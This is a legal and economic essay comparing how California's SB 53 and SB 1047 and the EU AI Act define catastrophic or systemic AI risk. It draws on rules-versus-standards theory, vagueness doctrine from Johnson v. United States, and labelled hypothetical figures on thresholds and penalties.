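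The two thresholds were probably not derived from a common measure of harm. Lawmakers halved the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 but left the dollar threshold at $1 billion, which raised the implied value per casualty from $10 million to $20 million. If they had been matching deaths and injuries to dollars, they should have reconsidered the dollar threshold too. The thresholds don't have to be equivalent, but the change looks more like the result of bargaining than of calculation.

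A legislature that picks a round number avoids most of the promulgation cost in Kaplow's model. It still gets a rule's predictability, but has no assurance that the number is a good one.

### What a developer can know before release

A company can check whether it is a large frontier developer by counting its computing operations and its revenue. Under the Act, a state department that recommends updates to this test should aim to keep it simple and checkable before training. The Act sets no such aim for the definition of severity.

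Before release, a developer has to estimate the chance that a future incident will exceed the Act's threshold of 50 casualties, and then decide whether that chance is "material". The Act gives no percentage, period or method for either step.

"Material" is ambiguous even when the probabilities are known. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to an incident with 60 deaths, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to one with a million deaths. Both incidents would exceed the 50-death threshold, so the threshold doesn't determine which risk is material. If "material" means reasonably likely, only the first risk may qualify. If it means important, the second risk is more material, because its expected toll is 10 deaths, compared with 0.6 for the first.

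A rough calculation suggests that the open term "material" matters more than the casualty threshold. If doubling the size of a disaster halves the chance of reaching it, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than 100 casualties has a 1 in 500 chance of causing more than 50. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 then only doubles the relevant probability. Two competent teams could disagree about that probability by far more than a factor of two, and a court could set the cut-off for "material" at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

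Causation is no easier to forecast. The Act counts contributions from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, so a developer has to consider theft of the model as well as misuse by customers, and judge whether its part in each scenario would be material. Oversight depends on the customer, which might require its staff to approve every action a model takes, only for them to approve 500 at a time without reading them. The developer can't know before release whether a court would call that supervision meaningful.

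Before release, a developer can be confident that some risks are too small to meet the definition. For larger risks, the Act leaves the developer to judge probability and causation.

### Thresholds that developers write themselves

The Act requires large developers to put some of that judgment in writing, in a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company might decide, for instance, that a model crosses its threshold if people without training can use it to complete three of the five hardest steps in making a pathogen. That would be a rule, but the company would have written it, and it would bind only that company.

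The legislature has passed part of what Kaplow calls the promulgation cost to developers. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, and they can revise a threshold without a new statute. But two companies may choose different thresholds, so the same model could count as dangerous at one and acceptable at the other. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the committee's September analysis.

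The penalty provisions also give developers a reason to avoid clear thresholds, because a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises extra safeguards once a model completes three of five steps, anyone with the test results can identify a breach. A breach is much harder to prove when the safeguards apply only once the company "judges the risk to be significant", so a cautious lawyer would recommend that wording.

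Other provisions limit this. Developers must publish their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish and justify any material change. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Because the frameworks are public, competitors or journalists can point out a vague threshold. But the Act doesn't set a minimum level of precision for thresholds.

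Companies had also chosen their own severity figures before SB 53, and these could be far higher. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, since rewritten, gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes and criticizes this definition in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*. Two thousand deaths is about 40 times California's threshold, and $200 billion is 200 times. The policy also covered only harm that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, a stricter causal test than SB 53's material contribution. Capability thresholds designed to catch only disasters on that scale would miss many that SB 53 covers.

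Kasirzadeh objected that the policy gave no rigorous justification for its figures, and that a company could argue for a higher death threshold to place its system at a lower risk level. She proposed that international groups of AI researchers, economists, ethicists and policymakers work out reasons for such numbers and decide how often to review them. The committee likewise gave no reason for California's figure of 50. But that figure is set by statute, so a company cannot raise it. Under SB 53, companies still have discretion over the probability estimate and the capability threshold.

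### Too much care and too little

The economic theory of uncertain standards helps to predict how developers will use that room. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee (1986) analysed how people choose a level of care when they don't know exactly how much a court will demand. Their analysis suggests why uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. A person who takes too little care might escape liability, which weakens the incentive to be careful, but taking more care also lowers the chance of being held liable, which strengthens it. The second effect tends to dominate when the uncertainty is small, and the first may dominate when it is large.

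An invented example shows both effects. A developer decides how much to spend on testing a model and pays a fixed penalty if a court finds that it spent too little. It chooses the amount that minimizes its testing costs plus its expected penalty. In the last two columns, the amount the court requires is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range.

| Penalty | Spending if the court requires exactly $4 million | Spending if it requires $3.5–4.5 million | Spending if it requires $0–8 million |
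|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $6 million | $4 million | $4.5 million | Nothing |
| $10 million | $4 million | $4.5 million | $8 million |

With the $6 million penalty, another $100,000 of testing within the narrow range cuts the chance of a penalty by 10 percentage points and saves $600,000 in expected penalties, so the developer spends up to the top of the range. In the wide range, the same $100,000 cuts the chance by only 1.25 points and saves $75,000, so it isn't worth spending. A more realistic bell-shaped distribution would give less extreme results, but the direction could be the same.

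Craswell and Calfee considered correcting these distortions by changing the penalty or the legal standard. A larger penalty can overcorrect. In the table, when the standard is very uncertain, raising the penalty from $6 million to $10 million moves the developer from no testing to twice the required amount. A clearer standard brings its spending close to the required $4 million at either penalty.

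California's lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. In the example, a $1 million penalty is too small to justify spending anything on testing, even when the requirement is perfectly clear. SB 53 itself doesn't require a set amount of testing, penalties for several violations could add up, and a developer may fear lawsuits or a damaged reputation more than the fine. But the penalty alone gives developers little reason to do expensive safety work.

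The threat of a penalty gives companies more reason to do cheap paperwork. If adding a risk to a published assessment costs $20,000 in staff time, and leaving it out might lead to a $1 million penalty, the risk is worth adding whenever the chance of the penalty exceeds 2 per cent. Companies will probably publish long documents that mention every conceivable risk, whether or not they test for each one thoroughly.

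Companies may also prefer a clear rule that is less favourable to them. Baker and Raskolnikov explain why in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. Greater uncertainty makes a firm's efforts more likely to fall short of the law and also more likely to exceed it by a wide margin, but the firm gains nothing from the excess. A 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog adds that uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to lead to action. Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and an office with limited staff would probably start with the worst cases.

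Industry lobbying on the bill partly fits this account. The whistleblower provisions protect employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Three trade associations called those terms inherently subjective and asked for a "brightline threshold". A clearer test would also help employees, who have to decide whether to speak before anyone has been hurt. They need only reasonable cause for their belief, but 30 deaths would be below the threshold for catastrophic risk, so an employee who expects that many would have to rely on another provision or law.

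### How people respond to sharp lines and vague words

Craswell and Calfee assume an actor who calculates without bias. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, drops that assumption. He starts with a familiar problem with sharp lines. In his example, a town bans noise above 100 decibels at night, and a reveller plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour. The reveller could close the window with almost no effort, but the rule gives him no reason to.

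A developer can adjust its forecast of a death toll, even though it can't set the toll itself. It might assume that an attacker strikes one building instead of five, or that emergency services respond quickly, and arrive at a worst case of 45 casualties, and each assumption could be defensible on its own.

Korobkin's second point about the reveller is that a clear rule can also change people's sense of what is acceptable. Some neighbours turn down their music because they learn from the limit what the community expects, even if they don't fear a fine. For the same reason, others may start to think that 99 decibels is perfectly considerate. SB 53's number could have both effects on developers. It might lead a company that had planned only for thousands of deaths to take an incident with 60 seriously, but it might also lead staff to treat a risk of 30 deaths as outside their job.

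Open terms are vulnerable to other biases. In experiments that Korobkin describes, people assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit read the same facts, and each side tended to think the facts favoured it. Similarly, a developer that has spent heavily on a model could sincerely conclude that the model's risks are not material. The Act increases this danger because the company both sets the capability threshold and assesses the model against it. Korobkin notes that risk aversion has the opposite effect, since people who fear a penalty keep well within a limit when they are unsure where it lies. He doesn't claim to know which tendency is stronger.

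Judges are prone to a different error, hindsight bias. People who know that an event happened tend to overstate how likely it seemed beforehand, and Korobkin reports that even well-trained decision makers find this difficult to avoid. After a disaster with 200 deaths, a court deciding whether the risk had been "foreseeable and material" months earlier would be tempted to say yes. Knowing the outcome doesn't distort the casualty count in this way, because the count is supposed to depend on the outcome.

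So the same words could seem too lenient before a disaster and too strict after it, because a developer might dismiss a risk that a judge later finds obvious. Korobkin expects hindsight to distort judgments less when a standard refers to something stable, such as industry practice, than when it refers to reasonableness. Under SB 53, published capability thresholds could provide that stable reference. If most developers had treated a certain test score as dangerous before the disaster, a court could compare the defendant's conduct with theirs. But the thresholds would have to be clear enough to compare, and developers have reason to avoid making them clear.

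### Copying the definition

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Kaplow pointed out that once one jurisdiction has designed a rule, others can copy it cheaply, so each has less reason to invest in designing a good one. Suppose a study of the right casualty threshold would cost $3 million, and the better threshold would save $1 million in each of five states. Together the states would save $5 million, more than the study costs, but no state would recover the cost alone, so each would rather wait for another to pay. If one state adopts a round number without a study, the others can copy that instead.

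Copying a threshold also saves developers legal fees. A developer that sells the same model in five states needs one legal opinion if their thresholds are identical, but might need five if they differ. These savings grow as more states adopt the same number, which makes a poorly chosen number harder to change, since a state that improved its own threshold would raise every developer's legal costs.

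These savings apply mainly to rules. A state that copies "more than 50 people" gets the threshold's full meaning, but California's courts have yet to settle what "materially contribute" means, and another state's courts could read it differently. Two states with identical statutes could therefore apply the same casualty threshold but different tests of causation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how much the open terms can vary. Both it and SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. California's committee thought the two later bills defined risks similarly, but the version New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a narrower causal test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It used the phrases "probable consequence" and "substantial factor", along with a test of whether the harm could reasonably have been prevented. A disaster with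 a one-in-a-thousand probability can be foreseeable without being probable, so courts in the two states might reach different answers even if both laws set the same death threshold.

The open terms also carried larger penalties in New York. Before it was amended, New York's act banned developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In the invented example, a $10 million penalty combined with a very uncertain standard leads a developer to do twice the required testing, whereas California's $1 million penalty leads it to do none. New York's amended act takes effect in January 2027.

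SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting law in place of the state's reporting rules, provided the federal requirements are "substantially equivalent" or stricter. Suppose a federal law required reports within one day, but only for incidents with more than 100 casualties. Its deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days, but its casualty threshold would be looser, and the office would have to decide whether the law was substantially equivalent overall.

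## SB 1047's "comparable severity" clause and Johnson v. United States

SB 53 has a closed list of pathways, so a disaster that comes about in any other way is outside its definition. SB 1047, the bill that preceded it, ended a similar list with an open phrase. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, dates Governor Newsom's veto to 29 September. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has a severity definition called "critical harm". It covers four kinds of harm that a model causes or "materially enables":

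- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.
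- "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

The "comparable severity" clause is a residual clause, an open phrase after a list of named harms, meant to catch others like them. The bill doesn't explain why the clause is there, but the legislature's findings suggest that the drafters expected new kinds of threats and so couldn't list them all. The findings refer to "novel threats to public safety and security" and mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons only as examples.

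Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to plan a stadium bombing with ordinary explosives, and the attack kills 400 people. The attack involves no unconventional weapon, no cyberattack and no model acting on its own. Under SB 1047, it could be a critical harm only through the bill's "comparable severity" clause.

The listed harms provide only a partial measure of comparable severity. The $500 million figure is definite, and the bill adjusted it for inflation every year from 2026. But the bill doesn't define "mass casualties". A court deciding whether 30 deaths were of comparable severity would first have to decide how many deaths count as mass casualties.

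### What defenders and critics said

Defenders of the bill who called its definition clear were describing only the listed harms. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, summarized critical harm as mass casualties or incidents that cause $500 million or more in damage. In a discussion of the guide on the forum LessWrong, a critic imagined a governor who wants to shut down xAI's chatbot Grok over posts that he considers a threat to democracy. A defender replied that the bill is "very specific" about which harms count, and that the attorney general probably wouldn't win that case because it is a stretch to say that posts cause $500 million in damage.

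Neither summary mentions the residual clause, which would let the governor also argue that a threat to democracy is a grave harm to public security, comparable to an attack on infrastructure. He would probably lose, but the attorney general couldn't dismiss the argument just by citing the numbers.

A California Senate committee analysis lists a coalition of industry associations and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, among the bill's opponents. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that lawmakers amended the bill repeatedly after critics argued that it would stifle innovation. One amendment added a $100 million training cost threshold to the bill's test for covered models. A California Assembly committee also proposed changes that it said would clarify the bill's language and scope. The residual clause remained in the final text.

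SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols objective enough for an outsider to check easily, but the legislature didn't write the "comparable severity" clause with the same precision.

### Five attempts at one clause

SB 1047 was vetoed, so no court ever interpreted its clause, but American courts have long experience with a similar one in the Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984. At the time of the cases below, a felon caught with a gun faced up to ten years in prison. The Act raised the sentence to at least 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. It defined violent felonies to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

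In 1990 the Supreme Court told judges to use a "categorical approach", classifying each earlier crime by its legal definition rather than by what the offender had done. It did so because the statute referred to convictions, and because the record of an old guilty plea may contain no facts about what happened. To apply the residual clause, a judge therefore had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime and decide how dangerous it was.

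The Supreme Court tried four times to explain how to apply the residual clause of the Armed Career Criminal Act. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a majority gave up and struck the clause down.

| Case | Crime | What the Court asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| James (2007) | Attempted burglary in Florida | Is it about as risky as the closest listed crime, completed burglary? | Covered |
| Begay (2008) | Drunk driving in New Mexico | Does it resemble the listed crimes in kind as well as in risk? | Not covered |
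| Chambers (2009) | Failure to report to prison in Illinois | Do statistics show that these offenders are more likely to attack or resist officers? | Not covered |
| Sykes (2011) | Fleeing the police in a vehicle in Indiana | Does common sense, supported by statistics, suggest a serious risk? | Covered |
| Johnson (2015) | Possessing a short-barrelled shotgun in Minnesota | Is the clause too vague to enforce? | Clause struck down |

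Each answer worked for the crime before the Court but helped little with others. The comparison in James works only if a crime closely matches one on the list, and most crimes don't. Chambers relied on a report by the US Sentencing Commission, but no comparable report exists for tens of thousands of other federal and state crimes. The common sense in Sykes was hard to apply even to the Indiana statute in that case, which covered everything from a high-speed chase to failing to stop immediately for an officer.

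In Begay, the Court took a different approach, excluding drunk driving because it doesn't typically involve "purposeful, violent, and aggressive conduct". But the listed crimes aren't much alike in kind either, and three years later, in Sykes, the Court criticized this test as an addition to the statute and confined it to crimes of strict liability, negligence and recklessness.

Lower courts disagreed about what to examine. For conspiracy, some judges considered only the danger of making an agreement, while others included the chance that the conspirators would carry it out. For battery of a police officer, which can mean the slightest touch, some judges assumed the encounter could turn violent, while others thought that assumption insulted officers by discounting their training.

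Samuel Johnson's case raised another question because one of his earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Judges could consider only the danger that such a gun goes off by accident, or they could include the chance that its owner later uses it in a crime. None of the earlier tests resolved this.

Each of these rulings covered one crime, so together they never established a general rule. The Supreme Court treated its failure to find a general test as evidence that the clause was too vague, and overruled James and Sykes. It reached that conclusion after about nine years of cases, and AI catastrophes would probably produce cases far more slowly.

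### The two faults

The Johnson majority found that judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk of an imagined crime. In James, the majority had pictured an armed burglar meeting a police officer or being chased by a homeowner, while the dissent had pictured a burglar running away when an occupant shouts "Who's there?" from a window. Nothing in the clause gave judges a reason to prefer either account.

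Judges also couldn't tell how much risk was enough. They had to read "serious potential risk" in light of the four listed crimes, which made the phrase harder to understand because the risks of those crimes were themselves unclear. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day, and an extortionist may threaten violence in person or send a letter about an embarrassing secret.

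The Supreme Court said that each uncertainty might have been tolerable alone, but together they violated due process. Due process requires that a criminal law give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes and not be so vague that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

The government objected that dozens of criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk" or "grave risk". The majority replied that nearly all of these laws apply to what a particular person did on a particular occasion, and that it did not doubt such laws are generally valid.

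Three of the nine justices did not think the clause was unconstitutionally vague, although two of them agreed that Johnson's sentence couldn't stand. Justice Thomas would have excluded possession of a shotgun because it endangers nobody until the owner takes another voluntary step. Justice Alito, dissenting, would have saved the clause by applying it to each offender's actual conduct. Little, in *The Court strikes down the ACCA’s residual clause as vague*, likewise asked whether the categorical approach was the real problem. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment, *Johnson v. United States*, concluded that the Court had broadened the vagueness doctrine and cautioned Congress.

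In Welch v. United States, the Supreme Court (2016) held that Johnson also applied to sentences that were already final, so prisoners could ask for new ones. Not all of them succeeded, because the rest of the definition survived and a conviction for burglary, for example, could still count. But a prisoner who no longer had three qualifying convictions faced a maximum of ten years on the gun charge. The Act had imposed at least 15, so that prisoner's sentence was at least five years too long. Applying a vague clause can therefore lead courts to reopen the cases they decided under it.

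### Forecasts and real events

Nearly all the duties that SB 1047 attached to critical harm concerned harm that hadn't happened yet. Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer couldn't release the model.

A developer considering the stadium bombing in advance would have been in much the same position as the judges in James. It would have had to imagine who asks a model about explosives (perhaps a mining engineer, a student or a terrorist) and how a terrorist's plot turns out. Police might stop the van, the device might fail and injure two people, or 400 people might die. The developer would then have had to decide which of these outcomes was comparable to "mass casualties", and how likely such an outcome must be for the risk to be unreasonable.

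Johnson's shotgun also resembles a released model because its danger depends on what somebody does with it later. Justice Thomas's solution wouldn't have worked for SB 1047, because the bill deliberately covered harms that a model only enables.

The bill differs from the Armed Career Criminal Act, however, in ways that favour the bill. Under the Act, a judge had to assess an imaginary crime even if everyone knew what the defendant had actually done, whereas a developer would have assessed one real model that it could test. Releasing that model would also have been particular conduct on a particular occasion, which is what ordinary "substantial risk" laws deal with. If someone fires a gun over a crowd and hits nobody, a jury still has to estimate the danger, but it can use evidence of where the crowd stood and where the gun was pointing.

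The Court's reasons for ignoring actual conduct don't carry over to SB 1047 either. Courts often have no record of the facts behind an old conviction, whereas the bill required developers to keep test results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The listed harms are also more alike than burglary and extortion, since all involve mass casualties or, for two of the pathways, at least $500 million in damage. A court would have had better grounds to uphold this clause than the one in Johnson, even when applied to forecasts. But developers could still have found it very hard to predict which harms a court would consider comparable.

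The comparison with Johnson is weakest once a disaster has happened. After the stadium bombing, a court could count the dead and hear evidence of what the model contributed. It would still need to interpret "grave" and "comparable", but it would apply those words to real events, which the majority in Johnson allowed. A law requiring developers to report disasters of comparable severity would have the same advantage.

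SB 1047's reporting duty would have depended partly on a fact developers could confirm and partly on a forecast. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, defined as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways, including theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Staff might have confirmed a theft within a day, but they would still have had to forecast what the thieves could do with the model. Reporting every theft would have been the cautious response and, for something as serious as stolen weights, probably the right one.

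### A looser test for businesses

Johnson concerned prison sentences, while California's attorney general would have enforced SB 1047 through civil lawsuits. The Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982) that the Constitution allows more vagueness in business regulation. In that case, an Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside, which sold pipes, rolling papers and clips for holding marijuana cigarettes, sued before the village had enforced the law against it.

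The shop lost. The Court reasoned that economic regulation often has a narrower subject, and that businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. The Court was also more tolerant of unclear wording in laws with civil penalties, because the consequences are less severe. Flipside's owner did ask for guidance, and the village attorney told him to remove the items in one section of the shop. The shop never used the village's procedure for requesting an official interpretation.

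This reasoning applies well to large AI developers, which have lawyers and plan releases months ahead. But SB 1047 gave them less help than Flipside got from the village. The bill required a state agency to update the computing thresholds for covered models every year, but not the definition of critical harm. Developers did have to consider the agency's guidance, so the agency might have explained "comparable severity" there informally.

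A court might also have applied a stricter test than is usual for civil penalties. The village admitted that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and the Supreme Court said that this could justify a relatively strict test, although the fine was at most $500 for each day of violation. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, could bring a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the computing cost of training the model. For a $100 million training run, the maximum would be $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations. Justice Thomas, in a footnote in Johnson, classed fines that punish a failure to follow regulations as penal even if a civil court imposes them.

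Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes a doctrine under which the same wording can survive a vagueness challenge in a permissive context and fail in a strict one. A developer would have wanted the strict test. *Hoffman Estates* calls for more clarity where a law interferes with free speech, so the developer might have argued that publishing a model's weights is speech.

The two cases also differ on what a challenger has to prove. In Hoffman Estates, the Court said that a law like the village's is invalid on its face only if it is vague in all its applications. A bombing that kills 5,000 people is surely comparable to mass casualties, so under that test one obvious example could save SB 1047's clause. The Johnson majority rejected this reasoning, pointing out that the Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar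 would plainly have been unreasonable. It's uncertain how far Johnson applies to civil rules for businesses.

Surviving a constitutional challenge wouldn't make the "comparable severity" clause easy to follow. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance even though the village's own officials were confused about whether it covered certain items.

### Adding numbers to the clause

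A drafter could keep the list of pathways open but set a numerical threshold for harm. The clause might cover "any other harm to public safety that causes more than 100 deaths or $500 million in damage". The stadium bombing would then qualify without anyone arguing over whether it resembles a cyberattack, while an incident with 30 deaths and little damage would not qualify.

The number would also narrow the forecast. In this invented example, a developer estimates how likely its model is to enable a bombing of a given size:

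| Deaths in the attack | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| At least 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| More than 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

If the law says only "comparable severity", the developer doesn't know which row applies, and the chance it has to judge could vary by a factor of 50 depending on the row. If the law sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths, the developer knows that the relevant estimate is 1 in 5,000. It still has to decide whether that risk is unreasonable, and the threshold doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

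Settling how much harm is enough could still help, because the majority in Johnson objected to the combination of two uncertainties and thought either alone might have been tolerable.

Numerical thresholds work less well for harms that are hard to measure. Suppose forged evacuation orders empty a city for a week, nobody dies, and economists can't agree whether the damage was $200 million or $900 million. To cover such an event, a drafter would have to name it in the list or leave some of the clause open.

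## The EU AI Act's "systemic risk": who gives an open standard its content

SB 1047 listed three kinds of harm before its open clause, two of them with a dollar figure. The European Union's AI Act describes the gravest risks of general-purpose AI models without any figure for deaths or money. Article 3 of the Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact must result from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means through the products that other companies build on a model.

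Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents (which the Act defines separately) and protect the models from cyberattacks. The definition of systemic risk therefore affects which developers have these duties and which dangers they must look for.

| Part | Wording of the Act | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
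| Magnitude | "Significant impact on the Union market" | How much harm is significant, and how to measure it |
| Magnitude | "At scale across the value chain" | How many products or people the harm must reach |
| Probability | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" | How unlikely an event can be and still count |
| Causation | "Specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Whether a risk that weaker models also pose can count |
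| Pathway | Effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | Very little, because almost any route to harm fits |
| Exclusions | None | |

A literal reading of the definition could exclude some disasters. If a model helped a group poison a town's water and 300 people died, the effect on public health would be obvious, but the effect on the EU's market might be small. A court would probably reject that reading, because *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, counts major accidents and serious consequences for public health among the systemic risks and presents its examples as an open list.

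The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are harder to apply to risks that depend on how many people use a model, which Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. A chatbot with a slight political bias does little harm to one user but could shift public opinion if millions rely on it. Because the chatbot needn't be especially capable, this risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models. However, another paragraph of the preamble, Recital 111 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), allows a model to count as posing systemic risk because of its "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Röttger and colleagues concluded that the Act permits regulators to consider reach.

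They also thought that reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe, although the milder harms were almost certainly happening already. "Systemic risk" may therefore cover both a small distortion in what 100 million people believe and a weapon that kills thousands, and the Act has no common measure for comparing them. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting only casualties and property damage, which leaves out distorted beliefs.

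### A threshold for computing power

The Act contains one precise number, a threshold for training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, so the threshold is a presumptive rule.

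The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer can count operations by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent for 60 days, perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts.

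Even this number is imprecise in practice, because the Commission accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error. A developer whose estimate falls between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25 can't be sure whether the true figure is above or below the threshold. That range is still narrow compared with the possible meanings of "significant".

A developer that wants to rebut the presumption bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can't rely on safeguards, since in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

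The comparison with "the most advanced models" makes a model's classification depend on its rank. The Commission says that the level of capability that counts as high-impact isn't fixed, and it expects that level to change. Suppose a model that was among the best in 2025 can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. By 2027 its developer would have a better argument that the model no longer belongs in the category, although the pathogen would be just as dangerous. The Commission acknowledged part of this problem in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which says that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for instance because of their reach.

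*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes computing power as a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk, and warns that such layered definitions can drift from their purpose. A developer can use the 10^25 threshold to determine whether to look for systemic risks, but not to determine whether a possible loss of €300 million is one of them.

### Seven criteria without weights

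The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Four are the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, and the types of input and output (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The other three cover test results and autonomy, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end-users (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

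The criterion on business reach includes another presumption, that a model has a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Otherwise the Annex doesn't specify how much weight each criterion carries, so it has the weakness Diver found in lists of factors. The Commission adds in an online answer that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive", but doesn't say how much autonomy is enough.

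None of the seven criteria measures harm, so an official could apply all of them without asking how many people a model might kill. The criteria help predict which models the Commission will designate, but they offer little guidance on which outcomes are grave.

A designated developer can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, under a provision reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The list could work a little like precedent, since other developers could compare their models with those on it. But if the list gave only names, developers couldn't tell from it why those models were classified as having systemic risk.

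### Guidance that does not bind

An official study can make an open standard almost as predictable as a rule, as in Kaplow's example of a ban on hazardous substances. The EU has published much material that might do the same for "systemic risk". How much it helps depends on whether developers can find the answer to their question in it, whether the people who decide cases will follow it, and whether it will last.

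The guidelines give detailed rules for counting computing power. For example, a developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps only the best ten must count the computing power used to generate all 100. They are less specific about how severe a risk must be, repeating the statutory definition without giving a figure for a "significant impact". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's overview, lists several sets of Commission guidelines issued by July 2026, and only these cover general-purpose models.

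The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote for developers, comes closer to addressing severity. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This makes the pathways much more predictable. But signatories set their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, much as developers do in their frameworks under SB 53.

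Developers don't have to sign the Code, but they have good reasons to follow it. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it may reduce their fines if they do. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way and can expect more requests for information. But signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only formal technical standards will do that, and the Code is a temporary substitute for them.

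The Commission also commissions studies, such as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. A study of "significant impact" with a similar checklist could greatly reduce developers' need for legal advice.

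But Kaplow's example assumes that judges will rely on the study, and the EU's studies often come with a disclaimer. The work by Röttger and colleagues belongs to a collection of six external studies for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the collection's editors warn readers not to treat the conclusions as the Commission's position. A developer can use such a study to see which arguments officials have read, but can't safely assume that officials accepted them.

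The guidelines carry more weight because the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, though they don't bind developers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also restrict the Commission to some degree. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines, and may breach principles such as equal treatment if it departs from them.

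The Commission can still amend or withdraw the guidelines openly, which matters more for slow decisions than for quick ones. Suppose a particular passage has a 25 per cent chance of being changed each year. If a developer relies on it for a decision that takes two months, there is a 95 per cent chance that the passage will remain unchanged throughout. For a model that takes 20 months from plan to release, the chance is about 62 per cent. If there is also an 80 per cent chance that the Court would agree with the passage, the chance that it both remains unchanged for those 20 months and matches the Court's view is about 50 per cent.

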